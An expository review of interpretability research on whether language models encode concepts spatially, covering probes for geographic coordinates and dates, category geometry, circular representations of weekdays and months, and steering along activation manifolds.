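# Spatial and motor-like structure in how language models represent concepts and chain reasoning steps

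## What spatial or motor-like structure would mean, and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Internally, it works with long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks reach their outputs, treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. They have found circles, curves and map-like arrangements among these points, and in some cases a model's progress towards an answer looks like movement from point to point. People also describe abstract thought in terms of space and movement, and several theories hold that human thinking works that way. This resemblance is a reason to compare models with people, but "spatial" and "motor-like" each cover several claims, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

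### Space and the body in theories of human thought

Conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in 1980, holds that people reason about an abstract target domain using a more concrete source domain. In the metaphor ARGUMENT IS WAR, speakers attack positions and defend claims. Leto, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, give the example of paying taxes as carrying a physical load, as when people say that taxes burden the middle class. The source domains are based on image schemas, recurring patterns of experience such as containment, a path, or one force pushing against another.

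The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more abstract theory, that of conceptual spaces. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) summarizes it as treating concepts as regions in a space with dimensions, distances and similarity relations. For colours, the dimensions would be hue, saturation and brightness, and two shades would lie close together if they look alike. The theory does not require such a space to derive from physical space.

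The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that a rat in a maze learns a cognitive map, an internal representation of where places are relative to one another. Such a map would let the rat infer things it never directly learned, such as a shortcut. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, holds this map. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a triangular lattice. Neuroscientists commonly link grid cells to path integration, which means tracking one's location by adding up movements.

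According to Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 account of embodied simulation, thinking of a hammer means re-running some of the sights, sounds and hand movements from past experiences with hammers.

Each theory suggests looking for something different in a language model. Lakoff and Johnson's suggests looking for a match between two domains, Gärdenfors's for distances that track similarity, and Tolman's for a layout that supports new inferences. Barsalou's suggests looking for sensory and motor content, which a model that learned only from text could get only through descriptions.

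### From text to points in a space

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "train" may be a single token, while a rare surname may be split into four. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has one vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's activation. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,048 numbers, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional activation space. Each layer updates a token's activation using that activation and those of the tokens before it.

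One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass, and it ends in probabilities for the next token. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the last step as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the vector that the model computes for the text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding of the candidate token y, a fixed vector. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A larger sum makes the token more probable.

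The model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text before running again. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, therefore spans many forward passes. "A step of inference" can mean a change from one layer to the next within a single pass, or from one written sentence to the next.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple function that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. A probe for language, for example, takes the activation at the end of a text and returns the probability that the next word will be French. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody thought to look for. It can also learn the wrong thing. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on signs that a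 text is about men.

Interventions go further by changing activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one copied from another run. If replacing the activation at "France" with the one at "Italy" in a question about capitals changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the copied vector encoded the country. In steering, the researcher pushes an activation towards a target. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual method, in which researchers average the activations for several true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and add the difference to a new activation to make it "more truthful".

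A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that needs no labeled data. It learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, or feature, is active on only a few inputs, and researchers name it by looking at those inputs. In Goodfire's list, one feature is active on words that begin with "Hor", and another on the word "correlation" and related statistical terms. The features in that list turned out to be parts of a curve along which the model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". None of their names referred to rhyme, so a list of features can miss a spatial arrangement that exists in the model.

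### Directions and curves

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park and colleagues separate three readings of it. The first is that the same change in concept gives parallel steps between words, so the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can read the concept off. The third is that adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. They prove that, under their definitions, the parallel steps between word vectors yield probes, while the matching steps between text vectors yield steering vectors. They also find supporting evidence in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta.

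Language models do not represent every concept as a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week lie on a circle. A circle is a simple manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which some quantity varies.

Curvature matters for interventions. Goodfire shows this with a small image model, not a language model, that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. The model's vectors for different car positions formed a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the slope. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled, and where the line crossed another part of the curve, the car jumped to that position.

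Pierucci and colleagues list several candidate forms, including directions and manifolds, and conclude that there is no accepted theory of how meaning is organized inside language models.

### A geometry with no source in space or the body

Each activation is a point in a vector space, so any set of activations has distances, angles and a shape, even the activations for a random sample of dictionary words. Finding that some concepts "have a geometry" is therefore uninformative until we know which geometry it is and what else could have produced it.

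Even distances between vectors need careful interpretation. Park and colleagues show that replacing every word vector γ with Aγ and every text vector λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all the dot products, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. Training scores a model only on its probabilities, so the training objective doesn't favour any of these versions. But distances and angles differ between versions, and a circle in one may be an ellipse in another. This argument applies to the final layer. To measure angles there, Park and colleagues had to add their own principle, that concepts which can vary independently should be at right angles. They implement it by "whitening" the word vectors, which means rescaling them to even out their spread in all directions.

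A good test of what geometry proves comes from category hierarchies. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from a requirement: pushing a model towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. From this they derive that the vector for "animal" has the same dot product with every animal word, so that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and a dot product of zero with every other word. Two shapes follow. The vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided solid, in this case a tetrahedron. And the step from "animal" to "mammal" stands at right angles to "animal" itself:

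ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

They tested this in Gemma-2B on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The held-out words scored close to 1 on that vector, as the theory predicts, and random words scored close to 0. Adding the plant-to-animal vector multiplied the odds of animal words over plant words by about 170 on average. The odds of reptile words over mammal words barely changed on average, although the odds for individual pairs typically rose or fell by a factor of about three. The test works on the output layer, where dot products alone determine the effect of an added vector, so it does not show how the model uses categories in earlier layers.

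Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five made-up categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these categories also formed polytopes and stood at right angles in the predicted way. So did animal categories in a set of random, untrained word vectors. Joy and sadness were also at right angles, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

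Part of the explanation is that almost any two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B. Similarly, any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. The other part is how the category vectors are defined, as a toy example from the critique shows. The example has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". With the scaling that Park and colleagues' definition requires, the vector for blegg is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for lant is a. Their dot product is 1/3, and the squared length of the blegg vector is also 1/3. The step from blegg to lant is therefore at right angles to blegg, and the same would be true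 for any nested categories.

Some of the evidence holds up despite the critique. When Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, held-out words no longer scored near 1, so real categories carry information that random ones lack. They also estimated parent and child categories from independently drawn samples of words, so that right angles would not follow automatically from the calculation. The real vectors still produced right angles, while the shuffled ones produced a cosine of about −0.2. Category membership can therefore be read from the word vectors, but the polytope is poor evidence for it.

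Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the readable part from counts of which words appear near each other. They score each pair of words by roughly log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two appear together and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance. They observe that the average score falls about exponentially with distance in WordNet, and prove from this decay that the main axes of variation among the word vectors must split WordNet's tree into broad categories first and then finer ones. In their example, one axis separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The pattern appears in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence alone, and in Gemma-2B's output vectors. The training objective may also contribute. *Language Models Represent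 and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work in which pressure to classify inputs pushes category vectors towards the corners of a regular polytope. Both explanations account for geometric structure without involving physical space or a body.

### Four questions and the evidence each one needs

Claims about spatial structure in a model tend to conflate four questions: whether the structure is present, whether the model uses it, whether it derives from space or the body, and whether inference steps act as moves within it.

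To show that a structure is present, a probe or plot has to work on examples left out of the fitting, and it has to do better than the same procedure applied to shuffled labels, random categories or an untrained network. A curve needs further evidence, because a smooth line drawn through seven points doesn't show what the model represents between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) requires two things before calling such a curve continuous. Activations between the points must occur naturally, and they must affect the output as intermediate values of the concept would.

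Researchers test whether a model uses a structure by intervening on it, because a model can contain a structure that plays no part in its answer. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on cyclic concepts that a model arranges in a circle without using the circle to compute. A convincing intervention changes the output in the specific way the structure predicts, and does so more than an equally large push in a random direction. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a push in a straight line may have moved the model's internal state out of the region where the model functions.

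Whether a structure is borrowed from space or the body is the hardest question, because the evidence has to connect two domains. A circle or line alone is not enough, since any cyclic or ordered set of words could produce one. Suppose instead that a direction separating high shelves from low ones also separates high from low social rank, and that pushing along it changes the model's judgements about rank. The two domains then share something. But English uses "high" for both, so a model that learned from word statistics might place them together without space having the priority over rank that conceptual metaphor theory claims.

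*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* notes that most accounts of how models represent concepts treat those concepts as static objects. These accounts therefore leave open whether models reason by moving from one state to another. Evidence for such moves would have to come from the states a model passes through on its way to an answer. The same operation should shift the state in the same way from different starting points, and the intermediate states should be ones that occur in ordinary runs. Changing an intermediate state should then change the final answer by a corresponding amount. The alternative is a lookup, in which the model goes directly from the question to a stored answer.

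### Three senses of "motor-like"

Some claims about motor-like structure concern bodily content in word meanings. For example, a model's activation for "kick" may encode that kicking involves the foot. Researchers can test this by training a probe to predict people's ratings of how strongly a word involves the hand, the foot or the mouth. Accurate predictions would show that text conveys a lot about bodies, but not that the model simulates movement in Barsalou's sense, which would require re-running something like the movement itself.

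A different claim is that a reasoning step changes a model's state the way a movement changes a position. One pace north moves a walker by the same amount wherever she starts, and "add three" might shift a model's state by a fixed amount whatever the starting number. This claim doesn't involve a body, and it requires the same evidence as a claim about moves within a structure.

Motor-like structure could also include preparation. In skilled movement, the later parts of a sequence are often ready before the earlier ones finish, which is why a typist sometimes strikes a letter too soon. A language model would show similar preparation if it represented the last word of a line before writing the first, and if changing that representation altered the words leading up to it. A probe that predicts the last word would not be enough evidence, because much text is predictable and an activation can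 contain information that supports a good guess but that the model never uses. Evidence of preparation would also not show bodily content, since a model could prepare the end of a line in advance without representing feet in its activation for "kick".

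## Maps of places and dates

The most literal place to look for spatial structure is in what a model has learned about physical space. Text contains many facts about where cities are and when people lived, so researchers can compare a model's activations with known locations and dates.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected the names of cities, lakes and buildings across the world, and made separate sets for the United States and New York City. For dates, they used the names of people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the titles of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each one through the model, saved the activation at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict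 its latitude and longitude, or its date, from that activation.

### How a linear probe draws a map

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, x and y, and that a model gave Oslo the activation (2, 0), Rome (1, 1) and Cairo (0, 0). Neither number is a latitude or a longitude. But the formulas

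latitude = 30 + 15x − 3y

longitude = 31 − 10x − 9y

put Oslo at 60°N 11°E, Rome at 42°N 12°E and Cairo at 30°N 31°E, which is where they are to the nearest degree.

This fit is not evidence on its own, because each formula has three adjustable numbers. Some pair of formulas will fit any three cities whose activations don't lie on one line, even if the activations are random. A better test is to predict the location of a city that wasn't used in the fitting. If the model's activation for Athens is (0.6, 0.2), the formulas give 38.4°N 23.2°E, which is within 70 kilometres of the city. A few dozen predictions this accurate would be hard to explain by chance.

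Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each coordinate, which leaves a lot of room for memorizing. They therefore chose the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates, and the second term penalizes large weights. They then scored the probes on names left out of the training. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average every time.

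| Dataset | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These results are strong for such a simple probe, except for New York. Replacing the probe with a small neural network barely helped and sometimes hurt, so the model represents the coordinates almost linearly. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving it the place name also made little difference, so it seems to compute a location whether or not the prompt asks for one.

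### Country labels or a map

The probe is trained on the true coordinates, so some of the geography could come from the probe rather than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen if the model had no map, only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could multiply "is in Norway" by Norway's average latitude, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. The world map as a whole would look good, even though Oslo and Tromsø, which are ten degrees of latitude apart, would land on the same spot.

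To check for this, they retrained the probe repeatedly, leaving out a different country each time. A probe built only on country labels would have no weight for the missing country. Their error score was the share of places that the probe put closer to a city's true location than it put the city itself, so random guessing scores 50%. Leaving out a city's country raised the 70B model's average error from 7% to 16%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference, though the probe could usually interpolate between the centuries on either side.

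Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the geography itself. They concede that a hierarchy of labels that ignore national borders, such as "is in Scandinavia", could produce the same result.

### Geography in word statistics

A model can pick up a lot of geography just from which words occur together. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the example of two English towns, Loughborough and Market Harborough, whose Wikipedia pages both have "market town" in the first paragraph and "Leicester" in the second. A model that learns to expect similar words after both names will probably have similar activations for them. The researchers found features in Mistral 7B, an open model, that had similar values for neighbouring places, but every prompt also named the country, province or state, which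 would produce some of that similarity by itself.

Text can encode the layout of fictional places too. Gurnee and Tegmark cite 2012 work by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places. It proves that, in simple word-vector models, this regularity is enough to arrange places on a curved surface from which a linear probe can recover their coordinates.

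*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests what word statistics can predict on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. It uses static embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and finds that they also predict coordinates and years of death. Language models do better, mostly because they put places in the right country and people in the right century. They improve much less on the order of places within a country or people within a century. Part of the remaining advantage comes from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries match Llama-2-7B on year of death, and match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, on coordinates.

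I don't think the map's origin in word statistics counts against it, since all of a text-trained model's information about Norway came from text. The missing detail matters more, because a map should give accurate positions at close range, which a list of labels can't do. Gurnee and Tegmark's New York results are consistent with this lack of detail. When they left out a whole borough, the 70B model's probe had an error of 43%, not much better than guessing. They attribute the poor fit in New York to the places being obscure, and expect larger models to do better.

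### Whether the model uses the coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the model uses the information they detect, so they also looked for neurons whose weights line up with the directions the probes found. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that responds to one fixed direction in the activation and adds another direction back. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons" that track location or date quite well on their own. One time neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set this neuron to different values while the model completed a sentence such as "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried.

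Researchers also switched off single neurons and looked for the words that the model then predicted worst. For one space neuron, the list included "Europe", after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". For another, the list was mostly codes for tropical climates. The model evidently uses some information about place and time, but the experiment doesn't show that it uses a map, because a neuron that only encoded "in Europe" would give the same result.

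In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the location coordinates encoded in GPT-Neo, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model had to complete "[city] is located in the country of". When they changed the activation at the city's name to make the location decoded by their probe less accurate, the share of correct answers fell almost to zero. Changing it towards the true location raised the share by only 0.2 percentage points, which they suggest is because the model was already near its best. The drop to near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because they report no comparison with a random change of the same size for this test.

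I find another of their experiments more persuasive. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last-layer activations, then pushed Tokyo's activation at an earlier layer towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the activations encode a map, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Random noise in the same set-up left the accuracy unchanged. However, the model's own answers do not pass through the added classifier.

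### Objects in a described scene

Knowing where Tokyo is takes only recall, but working out a layout from a description is harder because the positions are new each time.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses probes to isolate a three-dimensional subspace for object positions. The arrangement looks clean only after projection onto the main axes of variation. The paper then steers an object's activation along one of six directions in the subspace and counts a success if the model names that direction. Of 100 cases per direction, steering worked in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

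If the model derived its answer from an object's represented position, "in front" and "behind" would be two ends of one axis, and steering should work about equally well in both directions. The gap suggests that the subspace may partly encode the relation words themselves. This measure of success also doesn't distinguish between changing an object's represented position and making the word "left" more likely. A stricter test would move a lamp's represented position from one side of a book to the other, then ask where the lamp is relative to a third object that the intervention did not alter.

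In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare three kinds of spatial task, each in English, Chinese and Arabic. In the first, the model reads relations such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C" and has to relate two objects that the text never compares directly. In the second, it reads a starting direction and a series of turns and has to work out which way the traveller now faces. In the third, a written version of path integration, it reads a starting position and a list of moves and has to give the final position. The models had to answer with a single token, without writing out any reasoning.

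In English, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, got 49% right on relations, 28% on turns and 62% on moves. Linear probes recovered the relative position of the two objects with an R² of 0.37 at best, and the final position after the moves with an R² of 0.40 according to the paper's table, or about 0.25 according to its text. For the direction faced after the turns, R² was about zero at every layer, and the model's answers were close to guessing. Probe scores and accuracy were only loosely linked. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had about the same probe scores as Qwen but answered no more than 4% of questions correctly. That is far below chance for a multiple-choice test, so it may have failed to give answers in the required format.

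For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the decodable information peaked in the middle layers and dropped sharply towards the end. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the model builds spatial structure but doesn't integrate it well into its answer. I'm less sure, because the last layers have to produce the letter of an option, and the position is no longer needed once that letter is determined. Probe performance on Gurnee and Tegmark's place names levelled off in the later layers, possibly because the model wasn't answering a question.

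The interventions better indicate whether the model uses this spatial information. An and colleagues patched in activations representing a different position, and report that answers to the movement task shifted towards the corresponding route. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the last layers. Removing the sparse autoencoder features most related to space reduced accuracy on that task by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect. They report a larger drop of 29% for turns, but this is difficult to interpret because the model was barely above chance before the features were removed.

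On the movement task, the model seems to use an encoded position. But many of its errors were plain arithmetic mistakes, and An and colleagues suspect that part of its success comes from skill with numbers. A model could do the task by keeping two running totals, one for east–west and one for north–south. Whether those totals count as a position in a space is partly a matter of definition. The tasks' features also overlapped by only 12% to 18%, whereas biological cognitive maps support several kinds of spatial task.

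### Direction, distance and borders

In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) ask whether models have general concepts of direction, distance and topology (whether one area borders or lies within another), and whether these concepts combine. Their questions are about 506 electoral wards in England's metropolitan districts, for example whether one ward is both west of another and far from it.

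They report that, in most of the models, a linear probe could identify which of these concepts a question was about with over 99% accuracy. This is weak evidence of a map, since a question about distance contains the word "far" or "close". When they trained the probe on some of the words and tested it on others, such as training on "north" and "south" and testing on "east" and "west", accuracy fell to about 80%. To test composition, they added the activations for "Is X far from Y?" and "Is X west of Y?" and compared the sum with the activation for the combined question. The two were similar in the Qwen and Llama models. But some similarity was inevitable, because each activation was an average over all the tokens in the question, and the combined question repeats most of the words of its parts. They did not intervene on activations.

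Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72% of the three-option questions right, but it answered both a question and its opposite correctly only 49% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, it did so 26% of the time. It also switched from "close" to "far" at about 17 kilometres in yes-or-no questions, but at about 43 kilometres in multiple choice. "Close" is a vague word for people too, but a model that consulted one stable map shouldn't contradict itself so often about which places are west of others. Supplying the coordinates, distances and bearings in the prompt improved average accuracy by at most two percentage points.

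### From places to abstract concepts

There is good evidence that language models represent where places are at the scale of continents and countries, but much weaker evidence at smaller scales. Interventions show that information about location affects the models' answers, and in An and colleagues' movement task it seems to affect them as a position would. For places on Earth, I don't think anyone has yet ruled out that models work mostly from labels such as "in Europe". The models in the more recent task studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may have finer maps.

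A language model could encode a perfect map of the Earth without representing abstract concepts spatially. Latitude is a fact about Oslo, and encoding it can help a model predict text about Oslo, just as encoding the city's population can. An airline's database also stores coordinates, but that isn't evidence that it represents justice or debt as a place. Evidence that a model represents abstract concepts spatially would have to show it reusing its spatial directions for something that isn't a place, as with high shelves and high rank.

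Dates would be an obvious thing to try, because English speakers routinely describe time as space, with deadlines ahead of them and childhood behind. Gurnee and Tegmark found both places and dates in the same models, but they trained the probes separately, so their results don't show that the directions have anything in common. Chen and colleagues left two related questions for future work. They asked where a word like "human" would fall on the latitude and longitude axes, and how a push along those axes would affect a task unrelated to geography.

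## Days and months, and how models add to them

Calendar questions involve a step from one position to another, as well as the positions themselves, which were the concern with maps and dates. If the months lie on a circle, "What month is six months after August?" can be answered by starting at August and going halfway round. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, which raised the question of whether models answer calendar questions by moving around those circles.

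Two papers from May 2026, which share several authors, seem to conflict. Both study Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. One finds that moving an activation along the circle that represents the weekdays shifts the model's answer through the days in order. The other finds that the model computes the answer by ordinary addition, without using the circle.

### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues, explains the circle of months much as it explains maps of places. How often two months appear near each other, compared with chance, depends mostly on the number of months between them, so it is about the same for June and July as for September and October. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the value unchanged.

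Simple word-vector models learn vectors whose dot products match these scores as closely as possible. A made-up example with four seasons shows how a circle results. Suppose that each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with either neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. The following vectors reproduce every score:

spring (1, 1, 0), summer (1, 0, 1), autumn (1, −1, 0), winter (1, 0, −1)

The dot product of spring and summer is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and that of spring and autumn is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The first number is the same for every season, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The other two put the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. The scores are the only source of this cycle in the example.

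Twelve months need more coordinates. Karkada and colleagues prove that, after subtracting the average, the vector for each month has the form

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …)

where θ is 30° times the number of the month. The first pair of coordinates goes round once a year and draws the circle. The second pair goes round twice a year, the third three times, and so on, which adds ripples. In real text, the scores fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The size of each pair is then approximately

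aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

up to a common factor, where σ is larger if the scores fall off more slowly. With σ = 1, the second pair is about half the size of the first and the third about a third, so the circle dominates the plot. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. These predictions closely match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

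When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months, word vectors with a moderate number of dimensions still formed the circle. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year. A model can learn that December and January belong together because both appear near words about winter, even if it never sees the two names in one sentence.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the circle in a different kind of network. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained a small network to compress each record into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. When the network compressed each record to 1,000 numbers, the vectors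 it learned for the twelve months formed a circle. The months also formed a circle along the main axes of variation in the raw data.

The compression explains why the circle is useful. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the vectors have to overlap, so the presence of one word affects the reconstruction of others. This overlap can help, although earlier theory treated it as noise that a network must filter out. The presence of "December" is good evidence for "Christmas", so the network benefits when their vectors overlap. If all twelve months appear in a record, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out because the months are arranged in a circle.

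The same paper shows that the circle depends on how many dimensions a network has available. Prieto and colleagues generated artificial data with twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle. A network that compressed the features into fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, and there was no circle. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so cyclic data makes a circle likely but doesn't guarantee one.

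*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the symmetry argument to other shapes. It recovers the circle of months and also derives the sphere on which language models arrange celestial objects. Both shapes follow from the same kind of regularity in text, even though only the sphere resembles something in physical space. The circle of months therefore doesn't need to come from clock faces or other round objects.

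### Steering along the curve and across it

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the circle affects what the model writes, using four sets of questions. The weekday questions asked which day comes one to seven days after each day of the week, and the month questions were similar. The letter questions asked for the letter one or two places later in the alphabet. The age questions gave Alice's age and how much older Bob is, and asked for Bob's age.

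For each question, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contributed to the average for Wednesday. This gave seven points, one for each day of the week. After reducing the activations to their 64 main axes of variation, they drew a smooth curve through the points.

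They did the same for the model's outputs. Each output to a weekday question is a set of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else, so it is a point in eight-dimensional space. These points also form a loop. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. People make similar errors. In a 2015 study by Ellis and colleagues, cited by Wurgaft and colleagues, people who got the current day wrong usually named the day before or after.

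If the curve in activation space matters for the output, two activations far apart along it should give very different outputs. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of points along the curve of activations, in a straight line between activations, and along the curve of outputs. The first two numeric columns in the table below show how well each activation distance correlates with the output distance. The other two columns, where lower values are better, come from the steering experiment described after the table.

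| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure from normal outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Distance along the curve was the better predictor of the model's outputs in every task. The gap was widest for ages, which lie on an open curve through 91 points, and narrowest for weekdays. Some agreement between activations and outputs is expected at layer 28, because few layers remain in which the model could change its answer. Comparing the two distances is more informative because both use the same activations.

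To test cause and effect, the researchers ran a steering experiment. They took two averages, such as those for Tuesday and Friday, and marked 50 points along the curve between them and 50 along the straight line. They put each point into the model's last-token activation for 16 questions, let the remaining layers run, and averaged the outputs. Along the curve, the probability moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths in the four tasks, unrelated words together had more probability than any single day, month, letter or age.

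To measure this, they compared each output p with the closest point q on the curve of normal outputs, using

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. Adding up this quantity over each path gave the last two columns of the table. Straight-line steering departed from normal outputs 2.8 times as much on average.

The straight line skips days because it leaves the curve. But if the days differed only in their position on a flat circle, the answer would become vague instead of jumping, because a line from Monday to Thursday passes near the centre, where no day stands out. Real activations also differ in other ways, as the extra coordinates in the formula for the months suggest. Suppose that each day's vector has its position on a circle of radius 1, plus a coordinate of its own that is 1 for that day and 0 for the others, and that the model scores each day by taking the dot product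 of the activation with that day's vector.

The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday has half of Monday's own coordinate, half of Thursday's, and none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's. Monday and Thursday each score 0.55 there (0.05 from the circle and 0.5 from their own coordinate), while Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.2, all from the circle. The highest-scoring day therefore switches directly from Monday to Thursday along the line. A path along the curve passes through the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so each of them scores highest in turn.

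Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a smooth sequence of outputs, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the curve of activations, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Months and letters gave similar results. The fit was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

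Details in the paper's appendix reveal a flaw in the comparison between the two kinds of steering. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 main components of the activation and kept the rest of what the model had computed for that question. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with an average. Some of the damage, especially the unrelated words, may come from losing the rest of the activation. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

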